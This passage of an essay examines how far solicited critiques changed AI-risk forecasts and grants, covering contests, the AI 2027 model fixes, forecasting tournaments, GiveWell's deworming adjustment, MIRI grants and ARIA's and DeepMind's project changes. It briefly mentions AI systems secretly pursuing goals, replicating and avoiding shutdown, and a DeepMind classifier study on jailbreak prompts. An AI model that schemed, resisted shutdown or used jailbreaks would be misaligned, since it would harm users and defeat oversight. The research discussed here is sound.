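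The fund judged whether entries had changed its own mind. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit that it was a mistake. They planned for a separate panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant would still receive at least $200,000. Such an award would have shown that informed outsiders thought the fund should have changed its mind, but not that the fund had done so.

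FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, while the contest was still open, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid, and suggested that entrants submit their work to a contest that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023. The fund had published its initial estimates and thresholds but never produced revised estimates, so nobody can know whether any entry would have reached a threshold.

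### Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest

Open Philanthropy asked nearly the same questions with smaller prizes and no thresholds. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043, or on the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. They wrote that an essay could inform a judge by changing the judge's central estimate or the shape of the judge's probability distribution. A change in shape might matter for strategy even if the central estimate stayed the same. An essay could also clarify a concept or identify a point the disagreement depended on, and so show what research to do next.

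The third way doesn't change any numbers, so a record of revised probabilities would have missed some of the value the contest was meant to produce. But Schukraft and Favaloro gave two-thirds of the weight in judging to considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and only a third to clarifying concepts. One might therefore have expected some visible change in the judges' estimates.

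They also published the range of the judges' starting estimates, which was about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043 and about 5 to 50 percent for a catastrophe. A range like this is a weak baseline because only the two most extreme judges determine it. The other judges could change their minds considerably without altering either end.

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft named six winners but gave no probability estimates from after the judging, for individual judges or the panel. He cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they liked some essays for their clear arguments despite rejecting the conclusions.

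Several winning essays were sceptical of AI risk. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another that an AI was less than 1 percent likely to secretly pursue its own goals by default. Some readers concluded that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried, but the organiser told a reader that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views very much. The contest sought the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook, so sceptical winners were to be expected. Another reader then asked whether and how any submission had changed a panellist's mind in one of the three listed ways, but that discussion produced no figures either.

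The organiser had no obvious reason to play down the contest, and the prizes are consistent with the organiser's comment. Open Philanthropy had committed to awarding six prizes, so the six best essays would win even if they barely changed anyone's mind. Under the Future Fund's rules, by contrast, a $500,000 prize for a revised probability would have been evidence that the estimate had changed by a known amount.

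The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a panel made up only of Open Philanthropy staff, arguing that like-minded groups deliberate badly and that outside experts would be more likely to find the truth. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, but replied that the purpose was to update the organisation's own thinking, which outside judges could not easily represent. Schukraft's choice of judges seems right for measuring whether criticism changed Open Philanthropy's beliefs, though Thorstad's proposal would have helped more in judging whether those beliefs ought to have changed.

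Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to a forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute that had not been submitted to the contest. Schukraft called it the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. Even for this work, he did not say how much it had changed anyone's estimate.

### The corrections to the *AI 2027* model

The AI Futures Project's bounty provides the clearest measurement of a critique's effect on a forecast. *AI 2027* was published with a model of when a leading AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to pay $500 for the mistakes it identified but did not expect it to change their overall median significantly.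 Lifland later edited the reply to say that a significant change was plausible.

The authors then corrected the model and ran it again. They made corrections prompted by titotal and by a second critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500. They also added a few improvements of their own, which had a relatively small effect. One version of the model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In that version, with Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

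That revision multiplies the odds by 0.35. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for a smaller proportional change in the odds, a reduction in its estimated probability of AGI by 2043. The comparison is imperfect because the Future Fund wanted to change a person's considered belief, while the bounty changed the output of one model.

One coding error accounts for the part of the revision that the authors credited directly to titotal's fixes. The model set AI's current speedup of AI research at a factor of about 1.1, rising to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder existed. Between those points, the code increased the whole factor by equal proportions, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point, the square root of 1.1 × 8.5. Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point. The faulty version had AI accelerating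 its own development far too early. When titotal ran it backwards, it also implied that past AI systems had slowed research down, which contradicted the authors' estimates.

Fixing this error alone delayed the median by nine months, according to a comparison of two runs that used the same data and assumptions and differed only in the correction. News about AI progress could not explain the delay, nor could a change in the forecasters or their mood. Anyone with the code could repeat the test. Most revised probabilities cannot be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a person's judgement with one argument removed.

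Even so, readers cannot simply credit Johnson with the remaining 18 months of the 27-month delay. In a model like this, the effect of one correction depends on which others are already in place, so the separate effects need not add up to the total. Reporting each correction's effect both alone and as the last one added would have given readers a range for each critic.

Rerunning a model also misses criticism that does not correspond to a line of code or an adjustable number. The authors said they agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the historical data and lead to very different forecasts. This objection is arguably more serious than the coding error because it concerns how much to trust the model, but it added no months to the reported delay.

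On another point, the criticism seems to have pushed the authors further from titotal's view. The original model gave 45 percent weight to the possibility that each doubling of the length of tasks AI could handle would be easier than the last. titotal thought this was too much. The authors conceded that they hadn't developed their reasoning enough, thought about it further, and concluded that they should have given the possibility more weight. A single net figure can hide adjustments like this, where criticism improves the authors' reasoning without bringing them closer to the critic's view.

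### What the authors themselves came to believe

The model's output was always distinct from its authors' beliefs. In April 2025 Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the model predicted, because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he had not identified. In effect, he had allowed for some criticism before anyone made it. The dates below are the two authors' medians for AGI as listed by the AI Futures Project, which defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

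| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his July revision partly to the corrections to the model and partly to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, but he did not say how much each contributed. In November, Kokotajlo explained his own revision by saying that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. These explanations support the claim that solicited criticism caused part of the two-year delay in Lifland's forecast, but they provide much less support for a similar claim about Kokotajlo's.

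After that the forecasts moved earlier again. In April 2026 both authors brought their median forecasts for AGI forward by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August they moved them slightly earlier again. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

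The corrections moved the forecasts later, but subsequent events moved them earlier by a larger amount, so someone who compared only the April 2025 and November 2026 forecasts could conclude that the critics had achieved nothing. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put that acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The bug that titotal found had exaggerated this effect, so fixing it moved the forecast away from what later happened. Fixing it was still right, because the code did not do what its author intended. Criticism can therefore change a forecast without making it more accurate, and judging its effect on accuracy may take years.

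### Forecasters who argued for weeks or months

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested more directly how far argument moves people who disagree about AI risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast risks to humanity in four stages and were rewarded for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The AI experts gave a much higher probability of extinction from AI this century than the superforecasters did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group persuaded the other much.

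One possible explanation was that participants had not spent long enough on AI, which was one subject among many. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, forecast and debated over eight weeks. The concerned group spent a median of 31 hours on this and the sceptics 80 hours. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

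The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group moved 250 times as far in percentage points, but the two revisions were fairly similar in odds, which fell by a quarter for the concerned group and rose by a fifth for the sceptics. The gap narrowed but remained large. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

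Even these modest revisions may overstate the effect of debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The median of an 11-person group is the sixth-highest estimate, so one or two people near the middle can shift it. The sceptics' increase of 0.02 points in particular could easily be noise.

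Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the most promising questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Learning what actually happened would thus close only about a twentieth of the gap on average, so a critic should not expect an essay alone to close much of it. But the participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and a funder's staff may be easier to persuade.

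Participants who kept their estimates may have had good reason to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 of the earlier tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance to the score that AI achieved on a test of competition mathematics, while experts had given it 21.4 percent. The superforecasters would have done better on that question if the experts had persuaded them. This does not establish that the experts are also right about extinction, which depends on much more than how fast AI improves.

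### Joe Carlsmith's estimate after review

In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for AI risk into a series of premises, gave each a probability, and estimated about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI systems. Open Philanthropy solicited detailed reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith published many of them with his replies. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

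That at least doubles the odds, but the note gave no reason for the change. Some reviewers had thought his figure far too low and others far too high, so readers can't tell from the direction of the change which reviewers persuaded him, if any did. His estimate also included the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2070, so rapid progress in AI could have raised it without changing his view of how dangerous such systems would be. He had originally assigned a number to each premise. If he had published revised numbers too, readers could have seen which premise's probability had changed and compared that with the reviews.

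Beckstead had read the same exchange. In the Future Fund's announcement, he wrote that the reviews were helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes. He thought Carlsmith's probabilities were reasonable and the final figure perhaps somewhat low. The reviews apparently came nowhere near dividing his odds by 2.3 or tripling them.

### When a new probability should change a budget

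Odds are a good measure of how far a critique persuaded someone, but the benefit of spending money usually depends on the probability itself. If a programme would prevent one in every hundred catastrophes that would otherwise happen, it does twice as much expected good when the risk is 14 percent as when it is 7 percent.

Suppose a funder must choose between a $10 million grant to this programme and an equal grant to fight malaria, and calculates that the AI grant is better if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. Revising the estimate from 15 to 7 percent should not change the decision, even though that revision would have earned the critic $500,000 from the Future Fund. A revision from 6 to 4 percent should reverse it, but a change of two points may be only noise, so the funder would do better to seek more evidence before cancelling anything.

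Most funders divide a budget between causes. Suppose this funder has $100 million, and in each cause the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the cause already receives. The best split then gives each cause a share proportional to its importance. Let AI's importance equal the percentage chance of catastrophe, and the malaria work's stay fixed at 15.

| Chance of catastrophe | Best budget for AI work | Change from the starting budget |
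|---|---|---|
| 15% (starting point) | $50 million | – |
| 14% | $48 million | −$2 million |
| 7% | $32 million | −$18 million |
| 35% | $70 million | +$20 million |

A funder could reasonably ignore the one-point revision, because moving $2 million would disrupt grantees over a difference that might vanish the next time someone asked for an estimate. It should not ignore a fall to 7 percent unless something else has changed, such as the quality of the available projects.

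A revised estimate may not affect funding in a simple way. A funder that comes to see catastrophe as much more likely may also conclude that the problem is harder to solve, which could weaken the case for spending. A revised date for AGI may change which projects get money but not the total, since a funder that expects AGI in five years has little use for research that needs ten. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise thought that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response, because both were far too high. If a funder agrees, a critique could move its estimate from 1 percent to 25 percent, a 33-fold increase in the odds, without changing its spending.

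Outsiders therefore need to know both the funder's new probability and roughly what probability would change its decision. Without that threshold, they cannot tell whether a funder that leaves its budget unchanged has acted on the new estimate or ignored it.

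## Money moved between grants

When a funder acts on a critique, the effect should eventually appear in its grants. Money has been reallocated if it goes to different work than it would have under the funder's earlier plan. Comparing spending with last year's can mislead, because a growing funder may spend more on almost everything, including work it has come to doubt.

### Measuring against the plan

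Suppose a funder plans to spend 30 percent of a $50 million budget, or $15 million, on one research agenda. A critique then argues that the agenda is weak. Meanwhile a new donor joins, the budget grows to $80 million, and the agenda gets $20 million. Its funding has risen by $5 million, but its share has fallen to 25 percent. The reallocation is the difference between what the agenda received and what the planned share of the actual budget would have given it:

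reallocation = actual spending − (planned share × actual budget)

In this case it is $20 million − (0.30 × $80 million), or −$4 million. But the share might have fallen even without the critique. If it would have fallen to 27 percent anyway, the agenda would have received $21.6 million, leaving only $1.6 million of the shortfall to explain.

| Baseline | What the agenda would have received | Difference from the actual $20 million |
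|---|---|---|
| Planned dollars | $15 million | +$5 million |
| Planned share (30%) of the actual budget | $24 million | −$4 million |
| Share expected without the critique (27%) | $21.6 million | −$1.6 million |

The formula works only if the funder would have spread new money in the same proportions as the old. If the new donor had restricted the extra $30 million to preventing pandemics, the funder could have paid for the agenda only from the original $50 million, and the $20 million the agenda received would be $5 million more than planned. Outsiders therefore need to know both the amount and the source of the new money.

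### The deworming critique

Mass deworming programmes treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms, usually without testing them for infection first. GiveWell values these programmes mainly because treated children may earn more as adults. Its evidence for this comes mostly from one trial in Kenya, in which researchers followed up participants about 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell had assumed the gain in income stays constant for 40 years.

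In July 2022, McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that looks for cost-effective ways to increase happiness, argued that the follow-ups showed the gain shrinking by about 12 percent a year. They calculated that this decline would cut the total economic benefit by 60 percent and put nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its threshold of ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

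GiveWell had not asked for this critique. The institute noticed the problem while replicating GiveWell's analysis for its own research, and it contacted GiveWell before publishing. The critique seems to have won a prize in the contest that Vaintrob and colleagues ran that year, so others had invited criticism of this general kind. GiveWell announced its own contest afterwards, in September, and later gave the institute $20,000, partly because the critique had helped prompt the contest. The case is good evidence of how GiveWell responds to a strong critique, but it can't be counted as an effect of GiveWell's contest.

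According to McGuire and colleagues, GiveWell told them that it knew the data suggested a decline but thought its own model was more appropriate. By mid-August, Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, had publicly agreed that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight. GiveWell had already seen the data and kept its estimate, so new evidence about deworming is unlikely to explain its change of position. The critique, or the prospect of having to defend the old assumption in public, is a much better explanation.

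Cohen expected to lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 10 to 30 percent. He wrote that if GiveWell had made this change in late 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming since then, out of $55 million. This is an estimate of how past decisions would have differed, not a measure of money moved, because GiveWell had already recommended those grants.

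The final adjustment was close to the bottom of Cohen's range. Cohen, in *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains how the critics' 60 percent became 10. GiveWell already discounted the trial's results heavily, because it had expected a much smaller effect than the trial found. It now applied a separate discount to each follow-up, and the largest results got the largest discounts:

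| Follow-up | Measured effect (natural log of income or spending) | Portion GiveWell kept | Estimated gain in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 years | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| About 15 years | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| About 20 years | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The steep decline in the data became a gentle one. Extended over a working life, it gave a total benefit of 0.093, which is 19 percent less than the 0.115 under the old assumption. Because the estimates were imprecise and the researchers had measured income differently in different rounds, Cohen then gave only half weight to the possibility that the decline was real, which reduced the cut to about 10 percent.

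Cohen said the choice of half weight was highly subjective. Full weight would have doubled the cut but left it far below 60 percent, so most of the gap between GiveWell and its critics came from how each side handled the trial's implausibly large early results. In February 2023, the institute added a note to its critique accepting that GiveWell's higher starting value was reasonable and that a reduction of 10 to 30 percent was more realistic.

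GiveWell added the adjustment to its model on 3 April 2023. It credits the institute in its changelog and reports that estimates for deworming programmes fell by 10 to 12 percent. Few critiques have such a well-documented effect on a number a funder uses to make grants.

### Whether any deworming grant changed

GiveWell did not identify any grant that changed. When readers asked about the effect on funding, Kaplan, a GiveWell communications associate, replied that it could not yet say. The adjustment made no decisive difference for most locations. Kaplan gave Lagos state in Nigeria as an example of a place that no longer met the threshold of ten times cash. The estimate for the Deworm the World programme there fell from 9.9 to 8.9. GiveWell was evidently not applying the threshold to the decimal place, since 9.9 is already slightly below ten.

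The 10 percent cut could have changed few decisions, because it pushes a programme below ten times cash only if the programme started between 10 and about 11.1 times cash. The 60 percent cut that the critics first proposed would have pushed down every programme between 10 and 25 times cash below ten. Deworm the World's programme in Kenya, at 38.3 times cash before the adjustment, would have stayed above ten after either cut.

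Critics who report only the dollars they moved will overstate what they achieved, because the money would also have done some good where it was. If GiveWell moved $1 million from Lagos, at 8.9 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, to another programme at 10 times, that money would do about 12 percent more good.

It would be hard for an outsider to identify the critique's effect on later grants, because other changes may also have affected them. In the same April version of its model, GiveWell updated the costs of two deworming charities. It also became more worried that Deworm the World's monitoring data might be misleading, and less worried about data from another charity, Sightsavers. In June it replaced its single estimate for Sightsavers' work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had been equal to cash, with separate estimates for each province that ranged from 0.3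 to 21.4 times cash. Unlike the critique, which could only have ruled out deworming grants, that revision could have led to new ones.

A larger change came in 2022, when GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell wanted top charities to have a high likelihood of significant impact and was less certain about deworming. Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, told Devex that the programmes had received ample notice, so the removal was unlikely to be a hurried reaction to the critique. Many donors follow the list, so a fall in donations to deworming after 2022 would be very weak evidence that the decay adjustment affected funding. SoGive, another charity analysis group, also replicated GiveWell's deworming analysis, so even a change clearly caused by outside criticism might have had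 more than one source.

Three years later, GiveWell reviewed its grants to Deworm the World in India and concluded that it would make them again (*Lookback*, 2025). It found that the grants had probably achieved about ten times its benchmark, but serious problems with the data limited its confidence. For programmes this close to the threshold, a 10 percent adjustment could decide a grant, but so could many other uncertain inputs.

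### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

For its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy examined five results that MIRI considered noteworthy, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisers reviewing each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and decision-makers then met for a day.

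The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. But one thought relatively few computer scientists could have written a paper on how software can reason about itself. The foundation summarised its advisers' view of the total output as what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers largely agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

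Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000, for reasons that had little to do with the papers. It was unsure of its assessment, wanted more researchers and more varied approaches in a small field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI the right values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review. The review's findings therefore probably lowered the grant, and the compensation for staff time probably raised it slightly.

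The foundation wrote that it could have made a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. There was no earlier plan to compare the grant with, so it could count as a loss of up to $1 million a year or a gain of up to $500,000.

The 2016 write-up described $500,000 a year as the right level, given a strong chance of renewal the next year, and put off a deeper reassessment for two years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and described this as sooner than expected. A departure from a published timetable is better evidence of a real change than a larger grant alone would be.

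The favourable review that helped to bring this about concerned logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. MIRI had included this result among the five in 2016, but it had not written it up and had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano assessed it after a presentation, but none of the outside academics did, even though it later did the most to improve the foundation's opinion. The choice of material shown to reviewers may therefore matter as much as the choice of reviewers.

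### When grants grew without a new argument

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2.65 million over two years. In 2020 the foundation awarded $7.7 million, which MIRI (2020) described as a two-year grant.

| Year of award | Amount | Period | Average per year | What determined the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Doubts about the research, weighed against MIRI's other merits |
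| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million | A favourable review, and less concern about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.33 million | A committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years | $3.85 million | The combined judgments of the same committee |

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before. But who set the grant amount and how much MIRI was spending had both changed since 2017. A reader who saw only the amounts would probably guess instead that MIRI had won over its critics by 2020.

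Growth in MIRI's budget explains much of the increase. In 2017 the foundation was aiming to provide about half of that budget. In 2020 MIRI calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would together give it $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of its predicted budget, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. Half of that would have been $3.65 million, so the foundation was giving MIRI about $0.7 million a year more than its 2017 aim implied, a much smaller change than the tripling in the table. This comparison is approximate, since MIRI's predicted budget presumably depended partly on the grants it expected.

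### What grant databases leave out

The four grants to MIRI would be hard to interpret without the written reasons. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, has its own entry for the 2017 grant. The entry lists the amount and notes that MIRI expects to spend it mostly on salaries, but it does not mention the favourable review. It also does not divide the money between MIRI's two research agendas, so readers cannot tell how much went to the one that the reviewers had criticised. A grantee with general support can also drop or expand an agenda without any change in the funder's records.

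Multi-year grants distort comparisons between years. Adding up the four MIRI awards by date gives $3.75 million in 2017 and nothing in 2018, although MIRI was in the middle of a three-year grant. Outsiders can avoid this by spreading each award over its term, if they know the term. The 2020 entry doesn't include it, but MIRI's announcement does.

Two databases can also list different amounts for the same grant. Open Philanthropy's entry for 2020 gives $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives $6,243,750. MIRI said at the time that the other $1.46 million came through a partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. It later added that Open Philanthropy had decided against the partnership and that other funders had supplied the money. Someone who used only Good Ventures' records would miss 19 percent of the grant.

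Funders sometimes revise old grant entries. MIRI described the $1.06 million it was due in 2020 as the second half of its 2019 grant, which implies a total of about $2.1 million. The entry for that grant now lists $2.65 million, so Open Philanthropy probably added money and replaced the original figure. A reader who mistook the current figure for the original would misjudge what Open Philanthropy decided in February 2019.

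A database of grants also omits rejected applications, so it won't show that a critique persuaded a funder to turn down a $3 million proposal. It can miss partial effects too. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that internal discussions occasionally lead to substantial revisions before approval, such as a narrower focus or money for another hire, but the public sees only the approved version. The 2016 write-up on MIRI was unusually informative because it mentioned the larger grant that the foundation had decided against.

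### Testing a critique against Coefficient Giving's records

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Each of its funds now has a separate public database. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases contain the vast majority of its grants, and entries typically appear within a few months of an award, though some appear only after the grantee's announcement. Until mid-2025 the organisation also published a page for most grants with a short summary of the grantee's work. Outsiders can still look up most grants, but newer ones come with less of the context needed to connect an award with a critique.

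Other funders have similarly cut back on explaining their grants. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, explained its fund managers' reasoning in its earlier payout reports, which it considered excellent but time-consuming. It later launched a database with a short summary and the amount for each public grant.

The remaining data allow a rough test of whether a reallocation followed a critique. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, used the public entries of two Coefficient Giving funds to count 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. It forecast about $1 billion for 2026. Suppose a critique at the start of 2026 targeted an agenda that had received $40 million of the 2025 money, or 10 percent. If the forecast is right, the agenda would need $100 million in 2026 to keep its share. If it received $60 million, it would be $40 million short of that amount,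 even though its funding had grown.

The 2025 share is only a proxy for Coefficient Giving's plan, and one large grant can distort it. The average grant in the *Bulletin*'s count was about $1.8 million, but a single $20 million grant would make up 5 percent of the year's total. An outsider should sort the grants by agenda before calculating shares, and check whether the result holds without the largest grant.

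The comparison should also exclude money the funder had already promised. Suppose $30 million of the agenda's $60 million in 2026 consisted of payments on older multi-year grants. Only the other $30 million could have changed in response to the critique. If the funder cut new grants by a third, the agenda's total would fall by much less than a third, and an outsider who looked only at the total would underestimate the response.

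Unpublished grants are harder to account for. The *Bulletin* could not tell how much Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety outside the public entries. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* listed safety, privacy and the risk of helping a grantee's political opponents as reasons not to publish a grant. Grants for contentious AI policy work are therefore probably more likely to be missing than grants for technical research. If a critique persuaded the funder to move $20 million from technical research to contentious policy work, the public entries might show the cut but not where the money went.

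Entries that group several grants can put money under the wrong recipient and make a count of grants too low. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, a copy of one Coefficient Giving entry, covers three grants to three organisations, all for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models know what situation they are in. The heading names only one of the organisations and gives the amount as $444,000, while the description gives $408,971 and mentions an update in September 2025.

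Anyone planning such a test should save a dated copy of the database before the critique appears and another at least several months after the period ends, to allow for late entries. Relying on the funder to keep old versions is risky. Arnold Ventures, the organisation of the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold, once had a detailed online grants database, but Inside Philanthropy found that the organisation had taken it down. A spokesperson said few people had used it.

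## Ended projects and changed hiring

Grant records can show that an agenda lost funding, but not whether anyone stopped working on it. MIRI's researchers kept working on questions that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had doubted. When a group does stop, that is strong evidence that its agenda has changed, because its staff give up work they may have spent years on and the group loses whatever it still hoped to learn.

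An ended project or a change in hiring is much weaker evidence of why a research agenda changed than of whether it changed. To an outsider, a project that ends after a damning review can look the same as one that ends because its leader found another job.

### What to record about a stopped project

An outsider should find out when the work ended, when it was due to end, where the staff went, what reason the organisation gave at the time, and whether the work resumed under another name.

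A two-year project that ends on schedule has simply finished, even if critics objected to it in its last month, but one that ends after eight months needs an explanation. If the same people then pursue the same questions in a renamed team, the agenda has not changed. Reasons recorded at the time are more reliable than reasons given later, because people remember their former beliefs badly.

Work on an agenda can also continue without the team that led it. In a discussion of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, one participant argued that other parts of the community were still pursuing an agenda although its flagship team had gone.

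Projects often end for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the research. According to *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the person running that project was burnt out, and its money ran out while the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was still considering an application. The fund was also short of money. If a critique had appeared that month, readers could easily have assumed it caused the closure.

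OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on the risks of AI far more capable than people, less than a year after announcing it in July 2023. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and resigned that week, as saying that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities. Given his account, the team's end alone doesn't show that OpenAI had found the research unpromising.

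### ARIA's cancelled machine learning project

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI safety project that stopped or changed direction because of a commissioned review or a contest, and the project whose ending is best documented stopped for another reason.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million programme that aims to use mathematical proof to make AI and critical software safer. It planned to give £18 million of this to a non-profit for machine learning research, and funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). The non-profit's work was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*). In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had abandoned the process of selecting the non-profit.

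The programme's director, David Dalrymple, gave the reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the money would have paid for were likely to arrive anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select none of the teams, but he had not thought of dropping the process so close to the application deadline. Then the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

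AI progress was the reason for the decision, but a colleague's question prompted it. If an outside reviewer had asked the same question, the review would have deserved some credit for the timing but less for the outcome, since ARIA might well have funded nobody anyway.

A critic could also have wrongly taken credit for this decision. The researcher Adam Gleave had doubted that ambitious work on "guaranteed safe AI", the family of approaches that includes ARIA's programme, was tractable. But ARIA cut the machine learning work and expanded the mathematical work, which someone with Gleave's doubts would hardly have recommended.

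ARIA had called the cancelled work Technical Area 2, or TA2. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, confirms that ARIA moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools, but it uses "Technical Area 2" for practical applications, which still had money to allocate. Someone who searched for TA2 in 2026 could therefore wrongly conclude that the cancelled work had resumed.

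### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, decided in 2025 to give less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to a concept a person could recognise.

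Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the decision along with an experiment on whether the method was useful in practice. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. They had expected a classifier built from a few dictionary entries to work better on new prompts, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

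Instead, a simple classifier that used the model's whole internal state was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier limited to one dictionary entry could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

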